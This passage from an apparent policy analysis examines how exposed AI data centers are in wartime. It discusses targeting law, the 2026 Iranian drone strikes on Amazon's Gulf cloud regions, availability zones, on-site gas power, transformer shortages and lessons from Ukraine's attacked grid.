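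A training cluster with no users is a difficult case under these rules. Klonowska and Schmitt say a data center does not become a lawful target just because it once trained a model that an army later used. The Intercept asked whether an $11 billion Amazon site whose chips helped build Claude was now the equivalent of a bomb factory. Ioannis Kalpouzos, a visiting professor at Harvard Law School, answered that it depends on what the site is doing when it is attacked. He said it could be a lawful target if it is improving a model for current military operations. These rules apply once a war has begun. A preventive strike in peacetime would first have to overcome the UN Charter's ban on the use of force.

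The prevailing view is that an attacker unsure whether an object is civilian must presume that it is. The attacker therefore may not bomb a data center to find out what is inside, but Iranian media said Iran had done roughly that.

The rule of proportionality also prohibits attacks expected to cause incidental civilian harm that is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The United States and Israel hold that once an indivisible building is a military objective, an attacker need not count damage to its civilian parts. The International Committee of the Red Cross holds that the attacker must. On both views, an attacker must consider foreseeable physical harm elsewhere, such as patients who lose critical care. Inconvenience doesn't count, so an attacker would not have to consider people in Dubai who couldn't reach their bank accounts unless they went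 hungry as a result.

Moffet and Travers (2026), in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*, are much stricter. They argue that no bomb can pick out the military servers in a shared hall, so an attack on the hall risks being indiscriminate even if the army is using it. They consider the Iranian strikes likely war crimes. SMEX, a digital rights group in Beirut, says data centers should not be lawful targets at all. Klonowska and Schmitt thought there was too little public information for a definite judgment on the Gulf strikes, and that seems right while the public doesn't know what the buildings were running.

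Defenders must also take feasible precautions to protect their own civilians, which may mean keeping military computing out of data centers that serve hospitals and banks. South Korea, for example, has a separate military data center. Moffet and Travers compare data centers that mix military and civilian computing to a munitions factory in a residential area. Klonowska and Schmitt (2026) argue in *Data Centers at War* that peacetime decisions about location may determine the risk to civilians later. Moving military computing out of the commercial cloud protects civilians but also shows an attacker which building to hit.

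The owners of a site with both civilian and military uses may have to bear the loss if it is attacked. After the United States cut a private company's telegraph cables during its 1898 war with Spain, a tribunal denied the company compensation because its contract obliged it to carry official Spanish messages. Tech Policy Press suggests that cloud companies with military customers could also be denied compensation.

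### Losing a future capability and losing the power to retaliate

The comparison with the 1950s is weakest for training clusters. Bombers were the means of retaliation, so a Soviet attack that destroyed them on the ground would have protected the Soviet Union from retaliation. A country that loses a training cluster still has the same missiles, aircraft and submarines. Destroying the cluster therefore adds very little to Schelling's *h*, the gain from attacking by surprise.

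A rival still has a preventive motive to attack during a training run, but only until the run ends, because the owner can then copy the model weights to other places. Parked bombers, by contrast, were exposed every day. A rival that fears the finished model has less time to decide as the run goes on, and an attack in the last month would set the owner back further than one in the first. But the rival has to expect retaliation from forces it hasn't hit. The main dispute about threats to strike AI projects is whether anyone would take that risk.

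The counterargument is that this changes once AI systems run the forces themselves. If an air defense network needed distant data centers to tell missiles from decoys, destroying the data centers could blind it and expose the bombers and launchers it protects. *h* would then rise as it did with unprotected bombers, and less suspicion would be enough to start a war.

When armed forces rely on AI in a war, the data centers that matter most are the ones running inference, because the forces use models that are already trained. Training clusters would become similarly important if armed forces came to depend on retraining their models every few days, for example to keep drones working against new jamming. Losing a training cluster would then weaken those forces during the war itself.

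Maven speeds up the choice of targets, but American pilots could still fly without it. They would hit fewer targets each day, and how many fewer would depend on whether the army still has the 2,000 people whose work 20 can now do with Maven. Nuclear retaliation depends on Maven even less, because a submarine crew can launch at targets that planners chose long before. A government can keep it that way by making sure its retaliatory forces can work without a distant data center.

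## How exposed data centers are, and the strikes on Gulf data centers in 2026

An attack on computing power could achieve more when more of it is in one place. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how researchers find large data centers using satellite images, building permits and company announcements, all of which a foreign government can also get. The researchers are often less sure who uses a site, because AI companies rent much of their computing and keep the arrangements secret.

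### The largest sites

By early December 2026, Epoch AI had data on 99 AI data centers. Their computing hardware could draw 15.7 gigawatts, and the sites would need about 20.4 gigawatts including cooling and other equipment, compared with New York City's peak demand of 11 gigawatts. The largest site was Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, which belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. In early November the largest had been Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana.

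The table lists the five largest sites by power. It measures computing capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips (a 2022 model) that would match a site's performance. The last column estimates each site's cost from Epoch AI's average of $38 billion per gigawatt of computing hardware, so what the owner paid may differ.

| Site | Owner | Power of computing hardware (megawatts) | Computing (thousands of H100-equivalents) | Approximate cost ($ billion) |
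|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,475 | 47 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | 1,037 | 818 | 39 |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | 824 | 1,019 | 31 |
| Prometheus | Meta | 676 | 770 | 26 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 | 769 | 24 |

These figures are estimates, and about one in five of the power figures is probably wrong by more than a factor of 1.4, but the growth is clear. In September 2024 the largest AI data center had the equivalent of 100,000 H100s, and Epoch AI found that the record has doubled every seven months since. A cluster of 100,000 H100s needs about 150 megawatts for its hardware, judging by a smaller site in Globaia's republished version of the data. Colossus 2 does almost 15 times as much computing with about eight times as much power, because newer chips do more computing per watt.

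Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin should reach about 2,263 megawatts in the second quarter of 2028, according to Epoch AI. At the average cost, it would be an $86 billion site. Meta's Hyperion, New Carlisle and a Stargate site in New Mexico should each pass 1,600 megawatts in the same year.

### Shares held by sites, companies and countries

The five sites in the table account for about 28 percent of the power in Epoch AI's database, which covers an estimated 46 percent of the world's AI computing. This implies that the five sites hold roughly 13 percent of the world total. The estimate is crude because it treats power as a measure of computing, and uncertainty about the database's coverage alone gives a range of 8 to 22 percent. In late 2025, Epoch AI estimated that 13 large American sites held about 15 percent, so five sites may now hold nearly as much as 13 did then.

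Even if an attacker managed to destroy all five, most of the world's AI computing would keep running. The loss would hurt the companies that use those sites much more, especially one training its next model there.

Ownership of AI computing power is more concentrated than its location. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's total at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent at the start of 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI also estimated that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the total at the end of 2025, and that the five best-funded developers together probably used less than half. A developer that lost its main site could therefore rent computers now used for other work, if it could outbid the current users or if a government ordered the owners to make room. Capacity is short, though, and the replacement might be scattered among many smaller sites.

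Clusters in the United States had about three-quarters of the world's AI cluster performance in May 2025, and those in China had 15 percent, according to Epoch AI. China's share is lower when counted by ownership, with Chinese companies holding just over 5 percent of the computing power of leading AI chips at the end of 2025. Smuggling makes the Chinese figures uncertain. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China through 2025, about a third of all the computing power there.

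That would put China's total at around two million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so Colossus 2 alone now has about three-quarters as much computing as all of China had then. Huawei's large site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2. If each country destroyed the other's flagship, the United States would lose 14 times as much computing, although it would have far more left.

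### Stopping a site without breaking its chips

An attacker can stop a data center's chips without hitting them, by cutting off their electricity, cooling or network. The chips need power constantly. A rack the size of a wardrobe gives off as much heat as about 70 household space heaters, so servers have to shut down soon after the coolant stops flowing. In a training run, thousands of chips share one calculation and constantly exchange results, so losing part of the network can halt the whole run. Inference also needs a connection to the outside world, so that the chips can receive questions.

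Damage to a data center's buildings, power or cooling can put its servers and network out of use. The servers and network account for about $26 billion of the $38 billion in Epoch AI's average, and the buildings, land, power and cooling account for the other $12 billion.

The owner at least keeps the chips, and can restart them once power and cooling return. That may take hours after an ordinary power failure, but it could take many months if the strike has wrecked heavy electrical equipment, which is slow to replace. A long outage also does more harm in AI than in most industries because competitors keep adding computing power. If the computing power of the largest site keeps doubling every seven months, a site that is the largest today and then stands idle for 14 months will return with a quarter of the new leader's computing power.

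Large campuses have some protection because they consist of several buildings, and one drone or missile would be unlikely to stop every building unless they all depended on the same equipment. A typical building at one of these campuses needs about 150 megawatts in total, which makes it worth perhaps $4.5 billion.

### Drones over the Gulf, March 2026

The first large test of these ideas came the day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Early on March 1, Iranian drones hit two data centers in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. Another drone came down near a third AWS site, in Bahrain, and damaged it. The Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces, claimed responsibility.

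Amazon's notices are the strongest evidence about the damage. The company reported that the strikes had "caused structural damage" and "disrupted power delivery to our infrastructure", and that water from firefighting had caused further damage (quoted in Fortune, 2026, and elsewhere). In its first notices about the UAE, reported by 404 Media, Amazon said that objects had hit a data center and started a fire. The fire department then cut the power, including the generators meant to keep the site running through an outage.

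Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage*, citing internal reporting, put the loss at one site at 14 racks of servers, with others affected. Sprinklers had flooded equipment and cooling systems had failed. Fourteen racks is a tiny part of a large data center, but the water, heat and loss of power seem to have spread the harm far beyond the servers that the drone or the fire destroyed.

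In both countries, customers had trouble with Amazon's rented servers, file storage and databases, and with the control panel used to manage them. Software engineers recovered some services without waiting for repairs, for example by changing the storage system to run on the remaining equipment. They worked first on storage and one database service, because many of Amazon's other services depend on them.

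Amazon's estimates of the recovery time kept getting longer. Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), a copy of Amazon's status log for Bahrain, starts on the morning of March 2 with a report of errors in one part of the region. About three hours later, Amazon expected the recovery to take "many hours", and that afternoon "at least a day". Shortly after midnight, it said that drones were responsible and warned that the recovery would be prolonged. On April 30, Amazon wrote that neither region could support customers' applications, and it had stopped charging for them.

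On September 15, more than six months after the attack, Amazon said it could not restore anything that customers had kept only in Bahrain, or only in one of the three parts of its UAE region (Markovic 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*). It promised another update on Bahrain in early 2027. In the UAE, it was replacing equipment and would report on progress "in the coming months". StatusGator's October copy of the status page still listed the UAE outage as ongoing.

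### Why three zones were not enough

Cloud companies expect data centers to fail, so they divide each region into availability zones. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* describes the zones as physically separate data centers that back one another up after a local failure such as a fire or power cut. A customer who pays to run in two or three zones should barely notice the loss of one.

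The multi-zone design works when the zones fail independently. But Iran damaged two of the three UAE zones at nearly the same time, and the usual plans for moving work between zones failed because too little capacity remained.

At first the third UAE zone ran normally, except for some services that relied on the damaged zones. By September Amazon listed that zone as affected too. Bahrain lost one zone in March, and Amazon urged customers there to use the other zones or leave the region. A second zone failed in April, which took the whole region offline. InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026) reported that Amazon acknowledged the damage in Bahrain exceeded what its multi-zone services could withstand.

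This was a common-cause failure because the same war reached every zone in both regions. A company using Bahrain as the backup for its UAE systems would have had trouble in both places on the same weekend.

Backups stored farther away worked much better. Haranas (2026), in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, quotes Amazon as saying that most customers restored their systems in other regions by using backups or copying data they could still reach. Some had time to copy their data because the second Bahrain zone kept running for several weeks, and Amazon had told customers on the first day to consider doing so. Customers who permanently lost data had kept it only in places that Amazon couldn't restore. Some may have had little choice, since laws in many countries restrict where banks and public bodies can store their records. Amazon advised customers to consider those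 rules when picking a new region.

### Claims and counterclaims since March

The Guard widened its threats on March 31. It accused American technology companies of helping to choose people for assassination and named 18 firms as targets, including Microsoft, Apple, Google, Oracle and Intel, according to bne IntelliNews' *IRGC threatens to strike US tech companies in retaliation for assassinations* (2026). The list included G42, an AI company from the UAE, though news outlets often described all 18 firms as American.

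Iranian forces soon claimed to have carried out the threat, announcing strikes on an Oracle data center in Dubai and on Amazon's site in Bahrain, which they said they had "destroyed". bne IntelliNews reported both claims but could not verify either. The evidence for the two claims is very different.

A good deal of evidence supports the reported strike in Bahrain. Amazon confirmed in late March that the war had again disrupted its Bahrain cloud region, but it would not tell The American Bazaar or other outlets whether a drone had hit the building. According to NDTV, the Financial Times reported a drone strike on an Amazon data center in Bahrain on April 1. Amazon later reported that the region had gone completely offline in April.

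The reported Iranian strike on an Oracle data center in Dubai looks false, or at least greatly exaggerated. Dubai's government denied it, according to Khaleej Times' *Dubai clarifies reports of Iranian strike on Oracle data centre are false* (2026). The government has a reason to deny such strikes because it promotes the city as a safe place for business, but the next day it did report minor damage to an Oracle building. Debris from an intercepted weapon had fallen on the front of the building and hurt nobody, The Jerusalem Post reported. Lokmat Times' *Oracle Building in Dubai Internet City Sustains Damage From Falling Projectile Debris* (2026) describes the building as Oracle's office. The confirmed damage was therefore to an office building, not a data center.

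Computing facilities in Iran were also hit. On March 11 a missile, apparently American or Israeli, hit a Tehran data center belonging to the state-owned Bank Sepah, according to press reports. The bank reportedly pays the salaries of Iranian soldiers and of the Guard, according to w.media's *Bank data center targetted in Iran* (2026). On April 6 an airstrike hit a computing facility at Sharif University of Technology, also in Tehran. The evidence for this strike is better, because Associated Press journalists visited the campus. An economics professor told them that all the university's web services were down and called the university "a purely academic institution", according to Arab Times' *Airstrike Hits Tehran’s Sharif University, Disrupts Online Systems* (2026).

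Egypt Independent later counted at least five data centers attacked by Iran or the United States, and it listed a second missile attack on Amazon in Bahrain. It dates the first attack on the Bahrain site to April 30, about two months too late; that is the date of one of Amazon's status updates. Fighting had resumed by the end of August, when the UAE reported an Iranian drone approaching over its waters, according to Fortune (2026). Amazon was then still trying to replace its equipment within range of the same weapons.

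Investors do not seem to have abandoned data centers in general. Epoch AI judged in April that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz probably would not derail the construction boom but could slow it and disrupt the flow of Gulf money into AI. The Gulf states finance AI companies as well as hosting them, so a war there can affect a campus in Texas. Amazon kept its plan to spend $220 billion in 2026 and unveiled a $6 billion campus in Louisiana shortly before the September announcement. Amazon had already promised Louisiana $12 billion in February, before the war, so the new campus does not show a retreat from the Gulf.

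How insurers responded is less clear. Ordinary commercial property policies usually exclude war damage, so Amazon and its customers probably bore much of the loss. The UAE is now considering underground data centers, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*.

### From a Gulf cloud region to a frontier campus

Amazon's Gulf sites easily met the first condition for the kind of exposure that worried Wohlstetter, since they could not move and Iran knew where they were. They also cost little to damage compared with their value, and Amazon could not restore them within the months that mattered. It is less clear that they met the other two conditions. Losing the sites hurt banks, shops and delivery companies, but there is no public sign that it slowed the American campaign. Iran was already under attack, so it was not striking first, and damaging a cloud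 region could not have disarmed the United States.

The Gulf sites were within a few hundred kilometers of Iran, in countries that were taking fire because they had American military bases. Most of the largest AI campuses are in the interior of the United States, out of reach of short-range drones launched from abroad. An attacker would have to use long-range missiles, sabotage or a cyberattack, or smuggle drones into the country, as Ukraine did in Russia in 2025. It would also be attacking a country with a large nuclear arsenal. Iran was already fighting the United States, and had much less to lose than a government at peace.

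However, Ukraine struck Russia's data centers in October 2026 despite Russia's nuclear arsenal. The two wars are good evidence that a country already under attack will hit data centers, even those of a nuclear power.

The same damage might disrupt a frontier AI campus more than it did a cloud region. Amazon had at least divided its Gulf computing among zones so that one could take over from another, but a training run on a million chips has no spare million chips nearby. Racks of AI chips also give off much more heat than ordinary server racks, so they overheat sooner when the cooling stops.

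A frontier developer, however, would have less trouble than Amazon's customers did in protecting what matters most to it. It can store copies of its model weights in several countries, although each extra copy gives thieves another chance to steal them. In a strike, it would still lose the use of the chips and perhaps any work since it last saved its progress.

### Arguments about building abroad

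American companies build overseas mainly because they are short of electricity at home. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace say that limits on grid capacity, permits and public tolerance are tightening in the United States, while Gulf governments offer energy and money. By the researchers' count, America's biggest technology companies are spending some $670 billion this year on computing clusters, so even a short delay is expensive. Kahn wrote in March, after the first strikes, that the Gulf still had advantages that drew AI companies. Before the war, OpenAI and its partners had planned a large campus in Abu Dhabi, Stargate UAE.

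Speed is a weaker reason to build in the Gulf than it seems. Carnegie's researchers also find that American projects move faster than those in most other countries, so a company that can't get a grid connection in Virginia may get one sooner in Texas than in Abu Dhabi.

A data center's cost can be judged the way RAND judged bomber bases, by the price of what survives. Suppose, for illustration, that a $38 billion site has a 20 percent chance of being lost in a war during its useful life. To be as good a buy per surviving gigawatt as a safe site, it would have to cost about a fifth less, or around $30 billion. Servers cost about the same everywhere, so the whole saving would have to come from the $12 billion for land, buildings and utilities, which would need to fall by more than 60 percent. Cheap electricity would help over the years, and subsidies from the host country might too, but unless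 these are large, a place with a serious risk of war is a poor bargain.

Supporters can reply that foreign sites are a form of dispersal, because no failure of the American grid can reach them and an enemy would have to attack several countries to destroy them all. General Smith made a similar case for scattered air bases in 1960. The Gulf war gives this argument some support, since most of Amazon's customers recovered by using distant regions. But the prospect of fighting more countries did not deter Iran, which was already firing at the Gulf states for hosting American bases. The surviving copies were protected by their distance from a likely enemy, as being in another country gave little protection by itself.

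A foreign site also depends on the host country for air defense and permission to rebuild. An enemy might reasonably expect a weaker American response to a strike in Abu Dhabi than to one in Ohio, which would make the foreign site a more tempting target even if the buildings were identical. The host government can threaten to close the site or restrict who uses it, and it has more opportunity than a distant enemy to access the model weights.

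One political argument for building in the Gulf anyway is that countries refused by American companies will turn to Chinese ones. This is less persuasive while China has little computing to spare. Its companies owned only about 5% of the world's supply at the end of 2025, and they have plenty of customers at home. That could change if Chinese factories begin to make many more chips.

Two of the foreign data centers that Epoch AI tracks are in southern Malaysia, far from Iran and much closer to China. A site's use matters as much as its location. If a data center runs AI models for users in the region, other data centers can take over that work, provided they have room. A data center used to train a frontier model would need a replacement of about the same size, and very few of those exist.

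## Electricity supply and on-site power plants

A data center campus needs constant electricity, even if it is far from any war. Since 2025, American developers have increasingly chosen to generate power on site instead of relying entirely on the public grid. This protects a campus from some failures but exposes it to others.

### From the transmission line to the rack

Grid power arrives on transmission lines at high voltage, which wastes less energy over long distances. The lines end at a substation, a fenced yard of switches and large transformers that lower the voltage. Smaller transformers near the buildings lower it again. The current then reaches the racks through an uninterruptible power supply, a bank of batteries that takes over the moment the voltage drops.

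The table gives typical times for which each source can carry a site's load. Designs vary a good deal.

| Source of power | How long it can carry the load |
|---|---|
| Grid connection | Indefinitely, while the grid, lines and transformers work |
| Uninterruptible power supply | A few minutes |
| Large battery installation | About two hours |
| Diesel generators | A day or two on stored fuel, longer with deliveries |
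| On-site gas plant | Indefinitely, while gas arrives and enough units work |

The small batteries only have to last until the generators start. *Bypassing the Grid*, Thomas's 2026 analysis for the data firm Cleanview, describes gas engines that start in under ten seconds. Diesel generators can in principle run for weeks, but fuel becomes a problem at this scale because a gigawatt of them would burn roughly six million liters a day, or about 200 tanker truckloads.

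Some AI sites can manage with less backup because a training run can save its progress and resume after a power cut. At a site that runs inference, a power cut interrupts service to users. American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) describes the other extreme, a fully fault-tolerant design that duplicates everything, including the AI hardware. At Epoch AI's average price, this would add about $38 billion per gigawatt, so few companies are likely to do it for a training cluster. Duplicating only the power and cooling would cost far less.

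### How long a replacement takes

The backup times in the table matter most for short outages. If an attack or an accident destroys heavy electrical equipment, the owner has to replace it, and manufacturers are years behind on orders.

Before the pandemic, a large transformer took 7 to 14 months to arrive (Fayyaz, 2026, *24+ Month Lead Times*). Wood Mackenzie's *Mind the gap*, citing a survey from the second quarter of 2025, put the average wait in the United States at 128 weeks, or 143 weeks for the transformers that connect power plants to the grid. Switchgear, which connects and isolates circuits, took 44 weeks. ESS News' *US transformer market faces severe supply constraints* (2026) reported that by May 2026 the wait for the biggest transformers had reached four years in some cases.

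At the current pace of growth, if the largest AI site were offline for 128 weeks (about two and a half years), it would return with about one-eighteenth the capacity of the site that was largest by then.

However, these waiting times apply to an ordinary customer at the back of the queue. A government could move the owner of an attacked site to the front, and a company building several campuses could take a transformer from one of them if the voltages and connections match. This would probably work after the loss of one substation, but after an attack on many sites, the owners would be competing for the same few spares.

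Gas turbines are also scarce. GE Vernova, one of the three companies that make most of the largest ones, had orders and reservations for 116 gigawatts in mid-2026, according to Turbomachinery Magazine (2026). It expected to reach an output of 20 gigawatts a year in the third quarter. At that rate, the orders and reservations would take almost six years to fill, or somewhat less if its planned expansion succeeds. Foley reports in *The Queue Before the Queue* that the company has sold out until 2031. Siemens Energy told S&P Global that it had no free capacity until its 2028 fiscal year.

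Smaller generators are easier to get. Enverus, an energy research company, estimates that projects using engines, small turbines or fuel cells take 18 to 24 months to start operating, while a large, efficient combined-cycle plant can take 80 months. GE Vernova says it can install one of its trailer-mounted turbines in 14 days once the customer has it. A campus that makes its own electricity may also need fewer of the largest transformers, because power that travels a few hundred meters doesn't have to be at transmission voltage. A site that has lost its grid connection may therefore restore power faster by bringing in generators than by rebuilding the substation.

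### Power plants beside data centers

Elon Musk's company xAI made on-site power plants popular. In June 2024 it began bringing gas generators on trailers to its Colossus data center in Memphis, and the first chips were running by early September. Developers elsewhere faced much longer waits for a grid connection, up to seven years in the busiest part of Virginia. Thomas estimates that an AI data center earns $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt, so a gigawatt site that opened a year early would earn an extra $10 billion to $12 billion. The extra fuel for an inefficient generator costs little by comparison.

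By mid-2026 Thomas had found 59 American data centers with plans to generate their own power, totaling about 90 gigawatts. Developers had announced 92 percent of this capacity since the start of 2025. Only about 2 gigawatts was operating, three-quarters of it at Colossus 1 and 2. Another 1.1 gigawatts was under construction, 32 gigawatts had permits, and the rest was at an early stage.

Other counts are larger. Martos (2026), writing for Global Energy Monitor, which tracks power plants worldwide, found 189 gigawatts of gas power in development for American data centers, of which 16.9 were under construction. She counted any gas plant whose main customers are data centers, while Thomas counted only generation that belongs to a particular site. Bloomberg's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026) gives worldwide figures of 114 gigawatts planned and 2 operating.

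Developers will probably not build most of the planned on-site power plants. More than half of the data center projects in Martos's list do not name a manufacturer for their turbines or engines, and nearly a quarter have no start date. Enverus forecasts that on-site plants will serve 22.5 gigawatts of new American data center demand between 2026 and 2030. Even that would be about 36 percent of the capacity added in those years, a big change for an industry that used to buy nearly all its electricity.

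Since large turbines are so hard to buy, only one of the projects in Thomas's study plans to use them on site. The others mostly combine many smaller machines:

- Aeroderivative turbines, which engineers adapted from aircraft engines. Ten of them supplied 360 megawatts to the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, by January 2026. The developer, Crusoe, is building about a gigawatt there to start training before the full grid connection is ready, and the turbines can become backup power afterward.
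- Reciprocating engines, which work like large car engines. Stargate Frontier, also in Texas, plans 620 of them in ten blocks, with a total capacity of 2.58 gigawatts. Meta's site in El Paso will use 813 much smaller generators and stay off the grid for five years.
- Fuel cells, which turn gas into electricity without burning it. Oracle plans up to 2.45 gigawatts of them at Project Jupiter in New Mexico.

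Many of these sites also have large batteries, which cover outages and respond within milliseconds when a training run's power use jumps or falls faster than any engine can follow. One planned installation could deliver 339 megawatts for two hours, nearly the full output of the gas plant beside it.

### What on-site power does for resilience

An on-site plant can keep a campus running when a storm brings down transmission lines or an attack disables a distant power station. If the plant has many generators, it can also keep running when one breaks. Losing one of 620 engines cuts a site's supply by less than 0.2 percent, while a site with a single 400-megawatt turbine would lose its whole supply if the turbine failed.

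Spare gas turbines cost little compared with the chips they power. Martos puts the capital cost of a simple gas turbine plant at $1,375 per kilowatt, or about $1.4 billion per gigawatt. If turbines were available, a site could buy a fifth more generating capacity than it needs for less than 1 percent of the cost of the whole campus.

The spares cannot replace the fuel. Gas usually arrives by pipeline as the plant burns it, and an operator can't easily store days of it in tanks, as it can with diesel. The state of New Mexico blocked a pipeline planned for Project Jupiter before the project could open. Thomas now expects the project to miss its 2027 target.

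A small calculation separates the benefit of spare turbines from the effect of their shared fuel. A site needs ten turbines and has twelve, and each turbine is available 95 percent of the time. If they fail independently, the chance that at least ten are working is

66 × 0.95¹⁰ × 0.05² + 12 × 0.95¹¹ × 0.05 + 0.95¹² ≈ 0.980

The three terms are the probabilities that exactly two turbines, exactly one and none are out of action. The number 66 is how many pairs of turbines could fail. The site has full power 98.0 percent of the time and falls short for about 170 hours a year.

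If all twelve turbines depend on one gas supply that is available 99 percent of the time, the site has full power only when the gas is flowing and at least ten turbines work. This lowers the availability of full power from 98.0 to 97.1 percent. Two more turbines would cut the shortfall from broken turbines to less than four hours a year, but the gas would still be unavailable for about 88 hours a year, so no number of extra turbines could raise the total above 99 percent.

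A second source of energy helps much more. If the original twelve-turbine site also had a grid connection that could carry the whole load, was available 99.9 percent of the time and failed independently of the gas supply, the site would lack full power for about 15 minutes a year. That independence is doubtful because the United States makes roughly 40 percent of its electricity from gas, so a serious gas shortage could weaken the grid at the same time.

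### Averages in peacetime and in war

The 99 percent in this example is based on accidents and maintenance, which happen at more or less random times. An enemy would choose when to interrupt the supply, and might choose a week when the site was doing something important. A hundred short outages totaling 88 hours over a year may delay a training run by a few days. A single 88-hour outage at the start of a war could matter a great deal if an army was using the site to run its software.

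War also changes the odds, because an enemy may cut off the gas. If it has a 30 percent chance of doing so for a month, the site with twelve turbines would have full power about 68 percent of that month on average, and the site with fourteen about 69 percent. A second gas supply with the same 30 percent risk would raise the figure for the twelve-turbine site to about 89 percent, but only if the enemy's success against one supply were independent of its success against the other. An enemy with enough weapons and good intelligence would probably succeed against both or neither, so the two supplies would be exposed to common-cause failure, as in the Gulf.

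On-site generation also puts the power plant next to the computers it supplies. This can help the defender, who has one area to protect instead of a long transmission line and several distant power stations. But a single attack, fire or flood could damage both the plant and the computers, and crews would then have to repair both at once. A campus with 620 engines has plenty of redundancy against breakdowns, but the engines stand close together, while a grid can draw on hundreds of power stations spread over a continent.

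On-site power makes little difference against a country that can destroy the data halls directly, since the chips would be gone anyway. It is more useful against weaker attackers, storms, and attacks on the grid that may not be aimed at AI.

### Ukraine's grid under attack

Russia's campaign against Ukraine's power system is the best evidence of what happens when an enemy attacks a country's electricity supply for years. Before 2022, Ukraine had about 38 gigawatts of power plants that could run on demand, according to the International Energy Agency's *Ukraine's Energy Security* (2025). Occupation and attacks took away 19 gigawatts in the first year of the full-scale invasion. After another wave of strikes in the spring of 2024, only 12 gigawatts remained.

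Engineers restored 3 gigawatts before the following winter and continued to repair and add plants through 2025. That fall the energy ministry expected to have 17.6 gigawatts from all sources for the winter. Russia then resumed heavy attacks, and by mid-January 2026 demand was 18 gigawatts while the system could supply only about 11. Parts of the country, including Kyiv, were without power for 17 hours or more a day, according to the IEA's *Energy System Resilience*, a 2026 study of the lessons from the war.

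Ukraine's energy ministry counted 4,500 attacks on energy infrastructure in 2025, involving 1,800 missiles and 50,000 drones. Stubbe, Usenko and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lessons from last winter* that the power system did not collapse, though they judge it still highly vulnerable. Electricity imports from the European Union helped, often reaching about 2 gigawatts, close to the limit on trade.

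Ukraine could operate on 11 gigawatts because rolling blackouts spread the shortage and closed factories had reduced demand. An AI campus left with 60 percent of its power could shut down some racks and run the rest, but a large training run that needed all of them would have to stop or restart on a smaller scale.

### How fast Ukraine repaired the damage

Ukrainian repair crews restored damaged lines and substations within days rather than months, according to bne IntelliNews' *Ukraine’s wartime grid offers ten lessons in energy resilience, IEA says*. Mukhina (2026), in *Now on the 1,657th day*, reports that DTEK, the country's largest private energy company, reconnected more than 900,000 homes in a single week around the start of September 2026. But reconnecting a home may only require mending a line. Rebuilding a power station takes far longer, and Ukraine's generating capacity recovered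 much more slowly than its connections.

Repaired plants were also exposed to new attacks. Russia destroyed the Trypilska power station in the spring of 2024. In September 2025, soon after Ukraine had rebuilt it, 19 drones severely damaged it again. A plant rebuilt in the same place with the same protection remains vulnerable as long as the attacker has the weapons and intent to strike it again.

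An attack on a gas system can threaten many power stations at once, including ones that are not hit. Attacks in early 2025 cut Ukraine's gas production by 40 percent. Production recovered fully over the spring and summer, but a single attack on October 3 and 4 shut down almost 60 percent of it. Power stations that Russia had not attacked needed that gas, as did the boilers that heat Ukrainian cities. Ukraine had 13 billion cubic meters of gas in storage and could import more, which gave it time. A campus supplied by a single pipeline has no such reserve unless its owner provides one.

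### Small plants, sandbags and spare parts

According to the IEA's 2026 study, Russia had damaged or destroyed more than half of Ukraine's large, centralized generating capacity, but only 7 percent of its small, dispersed generation. Small plants are harder to find, especially new ones that do not appear on old maps, and crews can replace a broken solar panel or battery without shutting down the rest.

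The comparison probably overstates how much small size protects a plant. Small plants escaped partly because Russia preferred to attack large ones, which were more valuable targets. By late 2025 Russia had begun to attack smaller heat and power plants near the front lines, according to the IEA. If small plants supplied most of Ukraine's electricity, they would presumably attract more drones. They would still keep much of their advantage, because the attacker would need many more weapons to remove the same amount of power.

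Dispersed generation worked best for small, dispersed customers. A hospital in the city of Zhytomyr can run its intensive care and surgical departments for several hours on solar panels and a 30-kilowatt-hour battery. Kharkiv, close to the front, used heat pumps, small power plants and mobile boilers. It was better prepared in January 2026 than Kyiv, where more than 5,500 apartment buildings had no heat.

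A gigawatt campus uses too much power to copy the hospital's approach. The battery system that DTEK spread over six sites in 2025 can supply 600,000 homes for two hours, but a gigawatt campus would use the same amount of energy in 24 minutes. An AI company could buy power from a thousand small plants scattered across a state, but the grid would still have to deliver it all to one place. To get the full benefit of scattered generation, the company would have to scatter its computing too.

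Physical protection helped less. Ukraine's cheapest measures are sandbags, nets and gabions (wire cages full of stones), which stop debris and fragments. The next level adds reinforced concrete around important equipment and jamming against drones. In tests, both levels cut the damage from indirect hits by about half, according to the IEA. A third level, which puts equipment underground or in shelters that can survive a direct missile hit, is rare in Ukraine because it is extremely hard and expensive to add to an existing plant. Builders of new AI campuses could include some of this protection from the start, when it costs least.

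Spare parts helped most when they were compatible with Ukraine's grid. Lithuania gave Ukraine two large transformers that crews could install at once, because both countries had inherited the same Soviet voltages. Many other donations needed extra engineering, which caused delays. Ukraine has since created a national reserve of transformers, and the IEA suggests that countries consider keeping such equipment underground or in a neighboring state.

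Austria's grid operator has reduced its large transformers to four standard designs, so that one spare can serve many substations. AI companies could do the same across their campuses and store a few spares off-site. A large transformer costs several million dollars, while a gigawatt site at Thomas's rates earns around $30 million a day, so a spare would pay for itself if it shortened one outage by a day. But while manufacturers are this far behind, each spare a company stores makes a utility or another data center wait longer for its own transformer.

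## Chip factories and the slow effect of losing them

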